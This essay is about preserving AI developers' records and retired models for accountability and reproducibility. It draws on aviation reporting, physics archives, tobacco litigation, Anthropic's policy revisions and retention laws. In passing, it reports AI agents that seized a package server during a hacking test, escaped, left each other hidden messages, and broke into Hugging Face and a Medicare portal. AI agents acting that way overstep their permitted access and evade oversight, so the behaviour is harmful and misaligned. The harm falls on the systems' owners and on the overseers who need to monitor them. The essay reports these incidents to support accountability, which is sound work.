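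More detailed evidence comes from xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI and Apple for anticompetitive conduct. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of systematically destroying evidence. Its main witness was xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025 and has since joined OpenAI. He swore that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal and that Musk set their messages to delete within a week. He said he had not worked anywhere else in 25 years that used email so little. He also swore that executives made more sensitive information disappear sooner.

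However, he was talking about strategy, finances and how well the chatbot Grok performed, not about safety tests. In its *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas told X and xAI to finish handing over their text and XChat messages by 3 June, but it made no finding that anyone had destroyed evidence.

The closest thing to a vanishing safety record is a memo that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, sent to the company's independent directors in 2023. It was about Sam Altman, whom he thought they should dismiss. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he testified that he sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. The memo survived, and lawyers questioned him about it. Immunity from lawsuits would not have made him more willing to use ordinary email, because he was worried about people inside the company.

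The evidence shows that some leaders of AI companies prefer disappearing messages, but not that any record of a safety decision has been lost. OpenAI reconstructed what its on-call staff advised on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, so at least some of the important messages still exist.

### How aviation separates learning from blame

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

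The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Under its Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe what went wrong, and an analyst may call to ask for more detail. NASA then removes the names, returns the identification slip to the sender as dated proof of the report, and publishes many of the anonymous accounts in a database.

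The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
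- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents to determine their causes and has no power to fine anyone. Manufacturers and airlines help with the investigation but may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. Federal law bars the use of any part of the Board's report in a lawsuit for damages. The Board interprets this to cover its analysis and its conclusion about the cause, so victims can still use investigators' factual reports. An engineer can therefore help the Board understand a faulty valve without the Board's analysis becoming evidence against the manufacturer, and the plaintiff can still prove that the valve was faulty.

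NASA has received more than two million reports, but that total does not show how many people would have reported without protection. Growth in air traffic and easier online reporting may also have increased it. The effect of protection is easier to see in Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 protecting people who promptly reported aviation incidents. Reports to its air traffic control service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. However, the law also made it an offence not to report, and staff began to report many minor events, so protection explains only part of the increase.

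In *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987), Michal Tamuz found another reason that people report. After the FAA began using computers to detect aircraft flying too close together, reports to NASA increased, apparently because pilots who expected to be caught wanted the immunity offered for reporting.

### Too few companies to be anonymous

Removing the names from a pilot's report conceals who the pilot is because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If a state published an anonymous account of AI agents seizing a package server during a hacking test in July, readers could quickly identify the company. Officials can merge developers' reports into yearly totals, as California plans to, but the totals would omit the kind of detail that makes a pilot's report useful to other pilots.

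Airlines also all benefit from learning from each other, because a crash frightens passengers away from all of them. An AI developer that explains how its agents escaped, however, may reveal something about its training methods to competitors, whose salespeople may also use the report to win customers from it.

The aviation rules also give immunity only for inadvertent errors, such as a pilot mishearing an altitude. A company that releases a model despite a bad test has made a decision, which would not qualify. AI researchers also have no licences that a regulator could promise not to take away. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs or shares, or being named in the press, and a safety agency's promise would not protect them from any of these.

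### Confidentiality and whistleblowers in California

California's SB 53 adopts only part of the aviation system. It keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risk confidential, but gives developers no immunity for submitting them. The office that receives them may pass them to the Attorney General, and the law does not bar their use in court, so someone injured by a model could demand the company's own copy. A developer that fails to report a critical safety incident risks a penalty, but reporting brings little benefit beyond avoiding it, so developers have little reason to write more than the brief statement the law requires.

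SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the claim, but does not have to be right. Once the employee proves that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report.

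"Covered employee" means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The criticism of eligibility is persuasive because the people who notice problems may not fit the definition. An engineer who notices that agents are leaving each other messages on a package server may work on infrastructure, and the person who grades dangerous answers may be a contractor. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report illegal conduct, but much of what is worrying at a frontier developer is legal.

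NASA's aviation reporting program seeks thousands of routine reports from people describing their own mistakes, whereas a whistleblower usually reports someone else's misconduct after other channels have failed. Whistleblowers are more credible if they can point to a document, so they depend on their colleagues having written frankly.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that spares people a penalty if they meet stated conditions. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a modest one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Developers would promise not to sue outside researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith and reporting flaws responsibly. This would let more people look for problems, and developers would remain liable for any problems found.

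Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the model's design specifications and keep them up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct, but a patient harmed by the developer's ordinary carelessness might have no claim against the company. A developer might also be able to meet the publication requirement with a model card that is polished rather than candid.

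### What good records are worth to a careful company

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that records help careful developers more than they help the people who sue, contrary to the usual assumption in this debate. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, which may be stricter than industry practice. In a 1932 case, the owners of a tugboat were liable for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugs did not have one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could hold an AI developer to a voluntary standard in the same way, and the developer would need records to show that it had met it.

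Kierans and colleagues also cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation of governance can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. They contrast this with Japan, where researchers found that nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

A simple example shows when this argument holds. Suppose a developer would lose $100 million if it lost a lawsuit. With no records, it loses half the time, so its expected cost is $50 million. Records that make it look careful reduce the chance of losing to 20%, and records that make it look careless raise it to 90%. Let *p* be the chance that its records will look careless by the time a jury sees them. With records, its expected cost is 20 + 70*p* million dollars, which is less than $50 million if *p*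 is below about 43%.

Even a developer that knows it is careful has a reason not to keep everything, because *p* depends on hindsight as well as care. A company that encourages staff to object will have many objections on file, and after an accident one of them will look prophetic. Viscusi's experiments with mock jurors suggest that this risk is real even for a company that considered the dangers beforehand.

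Courts can change the calculation by counting missing records against a developer. If a developer without records lost 80% of the time, keeping them would be worthwhile as long as *p* was below 86%. The European Union nearly adopted such a rule in its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it abandoned in 2025. Kierans and colleagues explain that if a provider of a high-risk system had refused a court order to disclose evidence, courts would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless it could prove otherwise.

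### Protecting the report but not the conduct

The best rules protect analysis written to learn from a mistake from being used in court, but leave the original evidence available. A 2005 US federal law does this for hospitals. When a hospital sends its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, the analysis generally stays out of court, but the patient's medical record can still be used. A similar rule for frontier developers would protect the analysis they send to a safety body after an incident. The agents' logs, the test results and the messages from the week of the release would remain available to courts.

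That protection must come with a duty to preserve the originals, including chats in which staff make safety decisions, and a presumption against a company that deliberately deletes them. Otherwise, a company could send the safety body a well-written analysis and let the underlying evidence be deleted after 24 hours.

The body that receives the reports should be separate from the one that imposes penalties, as in aviation, where NASA collects safety reports and the FAA enforces the rules. A developer that promptly and fully reports an inadvertent failure could be spared a fine, unless it concealed the failure, ignored a known danger or seriously hurt someone. Victims should keep their right to sue in every case. Because a report can easily identify a company, the body that receives it should be able to warn other developers in confidence before publishing anything.

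Individuals need protection whether or not their company did anything wrong. SB 53 could cover every employee and contractor with relevant knowledge, and bar retaliation for honest objections made in ordinary work messages as well as in formal complaints. The researcher who doubted the biological test might still have to explain her message in court, but the company would be held responsible for ignoring it and could not fire her for writing it.

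## Keeping the documents: the record of what was promised and decided

A reader in 2046 could make little sense of a message like hers without the test plan she was criticising, her manager's reply, and the drafts, minutes and rejected alternatives from the days around the release.

Physicists have long known that published work leaves such things out. Physics Today's *AIP Urges Documenting Big Physics for Posterity* (2001) quotes Richard Feynman, who complained in his Nobel lecture that scientists write up their work "to cover all the tracks". Physicists also have one of the few large studies of how to fix this.

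### What the physicists decided to keep

In 1989, the American Institute of Physics began studying multi-institutional scientific collaborations and their records. By then, a single particle physics collaboration could involve hundreds of people from some twenty institutions and disband after ten years, and nobody felt responsible for its records. *Documenting Multi-Institutional Collaborations* (Warnow-Blewett, Genuth and Weart, 2001) reports that the institute's staff interviewed more than 450 scientists from nearly 60 collaborations, in fields from oceanography to medical physics. They asked who had started each project, who paid, who made the decisions and where the records were.

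The American Institute of Physics' *AIP Study of Multi-Institutional Collaborations*, a report on the study's first phase, covers 24 particle physics experiments and explains why so few records survive. Most physicists keep documents only while they expect to use them. Everyone agrees that good records matter during an experiment, but physicists lose or destroy them when it ends.

The staff found that only particle physics had its own way of organising projects, which would tell archivists where to look. They had expected every science to have one. In the other fields, an archivist has to find out, project by project, where people made the real decisions. The same is probably true of frontier developers. A safety framework names the officer who approves a release, but the argument that settled the matter may have happened elsewhere.

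Warnow-Blewett and colleagues most valued the records created when one group had to persuade another. A funding agency's file on a project holds the proposal, the budget, the reviewers' comments and the later progress reports. An accelerator laboratory's advisory committee keeps the proposals it received and the minutes of how it chose among them. Warnow-Blewett and colleagues wanted agencies to keep the files of all successful proposals and of the few unsuccessful ones that had caused serious debate. They would keep internal mailings, logbooks and personal notebooks only for the most important projects.

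| Physics record | What a historian learns from it | Nearest equivalent at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal file with reviewers' comments | What the team promised, and what experts doubted | The proposal to train or release a model, with internal reviewers' comments |
| Advisory committee minutes | How the laboratory chose between rival plans | Minutes of the safety group and the board |
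| Rejected proposals that caused serious debate | Which other choices were open | Proposals to delay, restrict or cancel a release |
| Contracts between laboratory and collaboration | Who was responsible for what | Agreements with external reviewers and government testers |
| Mailings, logbooks and notebooks, for major projects | How people reasoned from day to day, mistakes included | Chats, training logs, and drafts with their comments |

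Warnow-Blewett told Physics Today that only about 5% of the records were worth saving, and that documenting experiments properly would cost less than 1% of the grants. The US Department of Energy had already begun to rank its research projects. It kept the significant records of groundbreaking projects permanently, those of important ones for 25 years and the rest for ten.

In a companion volume, Warnow-Blewett, Genuth and Weart (2001) say their most important recommendation is that when a laboratory approves a project, it should require the team to name the person who will look after the records, and write that name into the contract. The Deep Sea Drilling Project, which helped to confirm the theory of plate tectonics, had no such person. Researchers now travel to study the files from each leg of the voyage, but an archivist told Physics Today that nobody realised at first that the files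 would have lasting value.

This advice would transfer easily to an AI company, except that a frontier developer's proposals and minutes may exist only inside the company, because it pays for its research with investors' and customers' money and rarely has to ask an outside committee for permission. A physics team's proposal also sat in a government file, so it survived even if the team threw its own copy away. Companies have a poor record of keeping archives. Warnow-Blewett and colleagues found that eight of the 37 companies that employed about half of all physicists in American industry in 1994 had professional archives of their own. They examined four of the eight closely, and two of those kept almost nothing except records of business operations.

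In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic says it intends to collect logs of all its critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. The logs are meant for security, but they could also help preserve the historical record. Historians would find them very useful, although a log is better evidence of what people did than of why they did it.

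### The short history and the long one

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Army released an account of the atomic bomb by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had commissioned it the year before. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens were ultimately responsible for the nation's policy and could meet that responsibility wisely only if they were informed. The book sold more than 100,000 copies and gave people outside the project enough physics to argue about who should control atomic energy.

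Groves also used the book to limit what scientists could say. In his foreword he wrote that it contained all the scientific information that security allowed, and that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Scientists could therefore safely discuss only what Smyth had covered.

The limits also affected later histories. Much of the nuclear physics was public before the war, so Smyth could explain it, but the chemistry, metallurgy and bomb design were largely secret. Rebecca Press Schwartz, who wrote her doctoral thesis on the Smyth Report, argues that this helps explain why people came to think of the bomb as mainly the physicists' work.

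A much longer history, which Groves commissioned in late 1944, covers construction, operations and administration as well as research in 36 volumes. Only a handful of copies existed. The government released parts of it over the years, but about a third of the volumes still contained secret passages when the Department of Energy began putting the whole set online in 2013. Officials removed some of those passages from the online version.

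Like the Smyth Report, a system card can teach readers a good deal while getting them used to discussing only what is in it. A historian who relied on cards would know far more about benchmark scores, which companies like to publish, than about training data. The longer history suggests a partial remedy. It was written while the participants still remembered events and the papers were at hand, and secrecy delayed it without making it less detailed. A developer could commission a confidential account of each major release and fix the publication date in advance. That account would still be an official history, written for the people it describes, so the underlying papers would need to be preserved too.

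### How the tobacco papers became a library

The tobacco papers that informed California's AI policy reached the public in stages. In 1994 someone anonymously sent about 4,000 pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The company sued to get them back and lost, and the university put them online.

Lawsuits then made far more documents public. Minnesota sued the main companies in the same year, and a judge ordered them to hand over about 39,000 documents that they had claimed were privileged. When they settled in 1998, they agreed to keep a depository of papers in Minneapolis open to the public for ten years. Later that year they settled with 46 other states and promised to post their documents online until 2010, a duty that a federal judge extended to 2021.

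All of those periods have now ended. The papers are still available because the university's library copied them before then, and its collection now holds more than 14 million documents. A court can make papers public for a limited time, but to keep them available, someone with no stake in them has to copy them before the order expires.

### A pledge to pause, and its disappearance

The previous version of a public document is often enough to check a promise. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still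 described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new policies for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The main differences are these:

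| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model whose safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy it | Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if every close competitor has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at a later stage | A recommendation for the whole industry |
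| A model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks | No threshold at this level; the next one is a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Plans for better safeguards | Tiers of required safeguards, with the later ones mostly undefined | A public roadmap of goals that do not bind the company |
| Regular reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models |

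Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. The changes concern what it will do when models become more dangerous.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Governments had acted slowly. One company might also be unable to implement some of the later safeguards alone, since stopping the most capable states from stealing a model would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic adds in the policy itself that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic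 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive made the same point to *TIME*, asking why the company should bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that publishes a report calling the risk too high and then carries on will not cause as much alarm as one that stops work. They also worry that other developers will weaken their promises without adding any new reporting, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Overall, though, they view the change fairly favourably, because they would rather a company admitted its limits than left a promise in place that it was not going to follow.

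How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the pledge had been. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments, though he concedes that the pledge could easily seem binding. Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, so he has a reason to play down the change, and the old versions only partly support him. According to Williams and Freund, the exception in the 2023 text applied to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, published in October 2024, Anthropic widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pledge was therefore much more conditional in 2025 than in 2023, which nobody could establish from the current text.

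Anthropic's own list of changes, at the back of version 3.0, would not have been enough either. The company explains eleven changes it made in October 2024. For February 2026, it writes only that the new version is a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. It does not plainly state there that it has dropped the pledge to pause. It is more open in the policy's introduction, where it contrasts the old commitment with the new approach.

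Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to keep the current policy on its website and record what has changed. Anthropic promises to keep past roadmaps available but makes no such promise about past policies. In practice, it also lists earlier versions on a public page and provides marked-up comparisons for some of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, so readers need that page to find the policy that applied at a given time. Anyone judging a decision from June, for example, would have to use version 3.3.

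### Who keeps the old versions

System cards change as well, usually in small ways. ConductAtlas, a commercial service that tracks policy documents, detected a new version of one card on 14 July and recorded the changes in *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026). Its software counted 251 altered sentences, but nearly all the differences were in spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and ConductAtlas found no apparent change to the safety findings. The main addition was a changelog. Its only entry, dated 10 July, lists new instructions from Anthropic that let outsiders repeat a test of how well the model searches the web.

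This edit was harmless and probably helpful. But readers could not have confirmed that from the new file alone, and even with both files they would have had to find one meaningful change among 250 trivial ones. ConductAtlas also published a hash of each version, which is a string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different hash. Someone who has kept a copy can therefore use the hash to prove that it is the version ConductAtlas saw, but no one can use the hash to recover a lost file.

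Dates are less certain. The tracker's previous copy was from 8 July, so its copies don't show whether the new card went online on the 10th, as Anthropic's entry suggests, or a few days later. An uncertainty of four days, which is rarely important for a web search test, could matter a great deal if a company rewrote a safety claim in the week of an accident.

Most people who want an old web page turn to the Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive. According to the digital rights group EFF, it holds more than a trillion pages, and journalists, researchers and courts use it every day. But it depends on a single organisation with many enemies. In October 2024, attackers stole its users' data and forced it offline for several days.

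The dispute over AI poses a slower threat to the archive. EFF reports that *The New York Times* has begun blocking the archive's software because it worries that AI companies will copy its articles, and that *The Guardian* seems to be following. EFF sides with the AI companies on whether such copying is legal, but its warning about the archive does not depend on that position. Reporters revealed several of the 2026 accidents, and newspapers sometimes edit or remove articles. If the archive cannot copy those articles, historians may have no independent record of what the public read at the time.

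Drafts are harder to save than published pages. Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren’t built to last* notes that cloud services such as Google Docs can hold the most detailed history of how people wrote a document, but an archivist needs the original passwords and login codes to extract it. Old file formats become unreadable, and careless conversion can misrepresent the original. A developer that wants to keep the drafts of a system card would have to export them, with their comments and dates, before the people who wrote them leave.

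### What the law makes companies keep

Laws now require developers to keep some of their documents. The simplest rule, in SB 53, requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the redacted text for five years. It covers only redacted text, so a developer that publishes its framework without redactions and replaces it a month later has no duty under this rule to keep the first version.

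The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required much more. A large developer would have had to keep its full safety protocol, with the date of every revision, for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. It would also have had to keep its test results for that time, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. The 2026 amendments replaced most of the bill with wording close to California's, and they seem to have removed the longer retention period.

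The European Union's Code of Practice sets several periods for developers that sign it:

| Rule | What the developer keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Text that it redacted from published documents | Five years |
| New York's bill as passed in June 2025, before amendment | Full safety protocol with dated revisions; tests and results that an outsider could repeat | While the model is in use, plus five years |
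| EU Code, technical records | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards; earlier versions of the general documentation | Ten years after the model goes on the market |
| EU Code, incidents | Information gathered about a serious incident | At least five years |
| EU Code, decisions | Key decisions in assessing and reducing risk, and reasons for choosing some methods | No period stated |

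Only the European rule on decisions covers much of the reasoning behind a document. It is a promising start, but a company could comply by recording that it approved a release and why, without mentioning who objected or what it rejected. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework. This justification is a kind of reasoning, but the developer writes it for the public after deciding on the change.

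When the retention periods end, none of these rules requires a developer to offer its papers to an archive. A developer that redacted a framework in January 2026 may destroy the missing text in January 2031 unless a lawsuit or an investigation requires it to keep the text longer. Under the rules of 2001, the Department of Energy kept records of even its lowest-ranked research for ten years, twice as long as California requires for the redacted parts of a frontier developer's framework. The rules for AI developers also don't cover what happens to the papers of a developer that fails or is bought by a competitor. Warnow-Blewett and colleagues advised temporary research bodies to give their valuable records to a university or a historical society before closing, and AI start-ups could do the same.

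A better rule would specify a small set of papers to keep for each major release: the proposal, the reviewers' comments, the minutes, any written objections and the alternatives the company considered. The developer would name someone to keep them, and after ten years would offer them to an archive that could keep them closed for longer. People might still write less frankly, because American courts can open a sealed archive. In 2011 federal prosecutors, acting for the British authorities, subpoenaed interviews with former members of the Irish Republican Army that Boston College had promised to keep closed until the speakers died. The courts made the college hand over some of them.

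Governments hold part of the record. The Presidential Records Act makes a president's official papers public property, so records of why the White House held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026 should be preserved. Scientific American reports that the Justice Department argued in April that the act was unconstitutional, and that in May a judge ordered White House staff to obey it while the case continued. He has so far called the act "likely constitutional", and his final ruling may determine whether the papers on GPT-5.6 are kept.

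### Papers that courts forced open

Lawsuits have revealed more of the AI industry's early reasoning than any retention rule has. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. About three weeks later, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

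Outsiders can usually only infer that developers publish to attract researchers, but in this 2016 email a founder said so in writing. One email does not explain what OpenAI or anyone else publishes today, though a historian of openness in AI would almost certainly need it.

OpenAI itself released the email in March 2024, a few days after Musk sued, to show that he had agreed with the plan. Lawsuits typically bring out papers this way, because each side looks for sentences that help it. In January 2026, Musk's side emphasized passages in Greg Brockman's journal about whether OpenAI would remain a non-profit. OpenAI published longer extracts in reply and accused Musk of leaving out the context. Readers could compare the two selections, but neither side had any reason to publish passages that helped no one.

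The subject of the lawsuit also limits what emerges. Musk's case was about money, control and the non-profit's mission, so the exhibits contain much more about those matters than about safety tests. Many of the papers the parties exchanged will never become public. The federal court in northern California, where Musk sued, publishes a model order under which each side must return or destroy the other's confidential material within 60 days of the end of a case. The tobacco settlements, by contrast, made documents public because the states insisted on publication as a condition of settling. If the state attorneys general now questioning OpenAI ever settle with it, they could ask for publication too.

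### The order to keep everyone's chats

A duty to keep records can also affect people who had no part in a company's decisions. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. *The New York Times* and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI over copyright, feared that people who had used ChatGPT to read articles without paying might delete their conversations and so destroy evidence.

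OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. For the next four and a half months, it had to keep deleted chats and temporary chats, which users had chosen because OpenAI would not save them. The order affected hundreds of millions of people. It exempted ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers and businesses whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data, so it applied to the users with the least bargaining power. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June. Wang also turned down users who asked to join the case to defend their privacy.

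OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September by agreement between the parties, but it had to keep what it had already stored. In November Wang ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the sample was unrelated to the case. If so, the publishers received 20 million conversations from people and companies to find fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. Removing names and addresses helps, but someone who described an unusual illness or a dispute with an employer could still be recognized.

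Judges had criticised Google for letting its employees' chats disappear. The legal duty to preserve evidence is the same for those chats as for ChatGPT users' conversations, but the records are very different. A few thousand employees write about a developer's decisions as part of their work and can reasonably expect the company to keep what they write, whereas ChatGPT's users were confiding in a product. A law requiring developers to keep release proposals, minutes and objections would not cover users' conversations.

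The logs of AI agents are harder to classify. OpenAI noticed the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal 54 days after it happened, so deleting every agent's log after 30 days could have destroyed the evidence. But the log of an agent working for a customer may also include that customer's private business. A developer could keep for several years a record of the commands an agent ran and the systems it contacted, while deleting the conversation on the usual schedule. Investigators would then know what the agent did, though they might not know who had asked it to.

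## Keeping the models themselves

A log records what an agent did on one occasion. To find out what it would have done if a customer had worded the request differently, an investigator has to run the model again. Outsiders can do that only while the developer still offers the model, often for less than two years. Developers call the end of that period retirement or deprecation.

*AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay on the website vale.rocks, gives the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 as an example. Plenty of articles describe the original model, but the public can no longer use it, compare it with newer models or test it for flaws nobody had thought of in 2022.

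Retiring a model also makes it harder for outsiders to check its system card. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Claude Opus 4, without safeguards, stopped 71% of prompt-injection attacks. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, Anthropic was retiring Claude Opus 4 in mid-June 2026, so outsiders who doubt the figure now have no public version to test.

### Findings that nobody can repeat

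In March 2023 researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that it was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% of the time in June. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime and found that GPT-4 had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime". They could check this because OpenAI still offered the March version.

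*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested whether models break a prompt into the same parts every time. One of them, DeepSeek V3.1, never returned a result. Sarkar later suspected that the test program had stopped waiting too soon, but the hosting service had by then withdrawn the model, so the cause is still unknown. The service also withdrew four of the eight models that did give usable results, all within ten weeks.

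In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI's models and seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five could be run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results.

One of the five had tested a way of improving the prompts that ask a model to summarize computer code. Most of its experiments used code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Of the three models in its final comparison, only GPT-3.5 Turbo was still available, and the original paper did not specify the version. Angermeir and colleagues ran a later version 30 times. The method still slightly improved summaries of Java, but its summaries of Python and PHP were now worse than those from ordinary prompts. Without the old model, nobody can tell whether the original finding was wrong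 or was right about a model that has since changed.

Missing files and unspecified software versions, which the researchers could have avoided, were at least as common a problem in these 18 studies as model retirement.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in the abstracts of medical research papers. In 42% of cases, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the papers mentioning Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after its retirement.

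The 42% is probably too low by now because it counts GPT-4o, with about 1,300 mentions, as having no retirement date. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI will withdraw the remaining GPT-4o versions from its developer service in January 2027. Wolfrath and colleagues used one of those versions to read the abstracts, so their study will also become harder to repeat.

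### What a model needs in order to run as it did

Dunn, Schultz and Musser (2026), in *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses*, compare a model to the software that runs a program. A scientist who keeps the instructions but loses the model is like one who keeps a program but has no computer that can run it. The weights are only part of what has to survive:

| What must survive | What it does | What goes wrong without it |
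|---|---|---|
| Weights, and a description of how they fit together | Hold what the model learned | Nothing runs |
| Inference software | Turns the weights into answers | Small differences in arithmetic add up over a long task |
| Settings | Control matters such as how random the answers are | The model may seem more erratic, or more consistent, than it was |
| System prompt | Gives the developer's standing instructions | Tone, refusals and stated opinions may change |
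| Harness and tools | Assemble each prompt, manage memory, search the web and run code | An agent may lose much of its ability |
| Classifiers and other safeguards | Block or divert risky requests | The restored model may look more dangerous than the product was |
| Hardware, or an emulation (software that imitates it) | Runs everything else | Speeds and some test scores change |

The harness may be the hardest of these to save. Dunn and colleagues note that Anthropic updates Claude Code, its programming tool, almost daily, and that users usually can't see the rules such a tool follows to shorten a long conversation, or keep those rules from changing.

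If only the weights survive, a future engineer could probably write new software to run them, which would recover most of the model's knowledge and style but not the product people used. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have the same weights, so the engineer couldn't tell from the weights alone how Fable 5 handled a question about viruses. The engineer would also need Fable 5's classifiers and a working copy of Opus 4.8, the older model that answered the requests the classifiers diverted.

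Even a complete archive won't reproduce every answer word for word. Sarkar sent models the same prompt several times, and in 72% of prompt-model combinations, at least one run identified different parts. A restored model should therefore give the same range of answers, each about as often as the original did. For comparison, a developer could store a few thousand test prompts with many of the original model's answers to each.

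Scientists can avoid some of this trouble by having a model write code and then keeping the code, as Dunn and colleagues recommend. That does not help people who need to study the model itself, such as accident investigators. Public weights solve only part of the problem. The models in Sarkar's study were open, so others could still run them after the host withdrew them, but perhaps not with the same software and settings.

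### What the developers have promised

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) contains the most detailed promise. The company will keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as it exists. It will also interview each model before retiring it and keep the transcript with a report on how people used the model.

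The promise does not define "significant", so it might not cover a research prototype like the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It also covers only weights and reports, not the old classifiers, system prompts or software.

Anthropic first tried the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was mostly neutral about its retirement. The model asked for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic acted on both requests.

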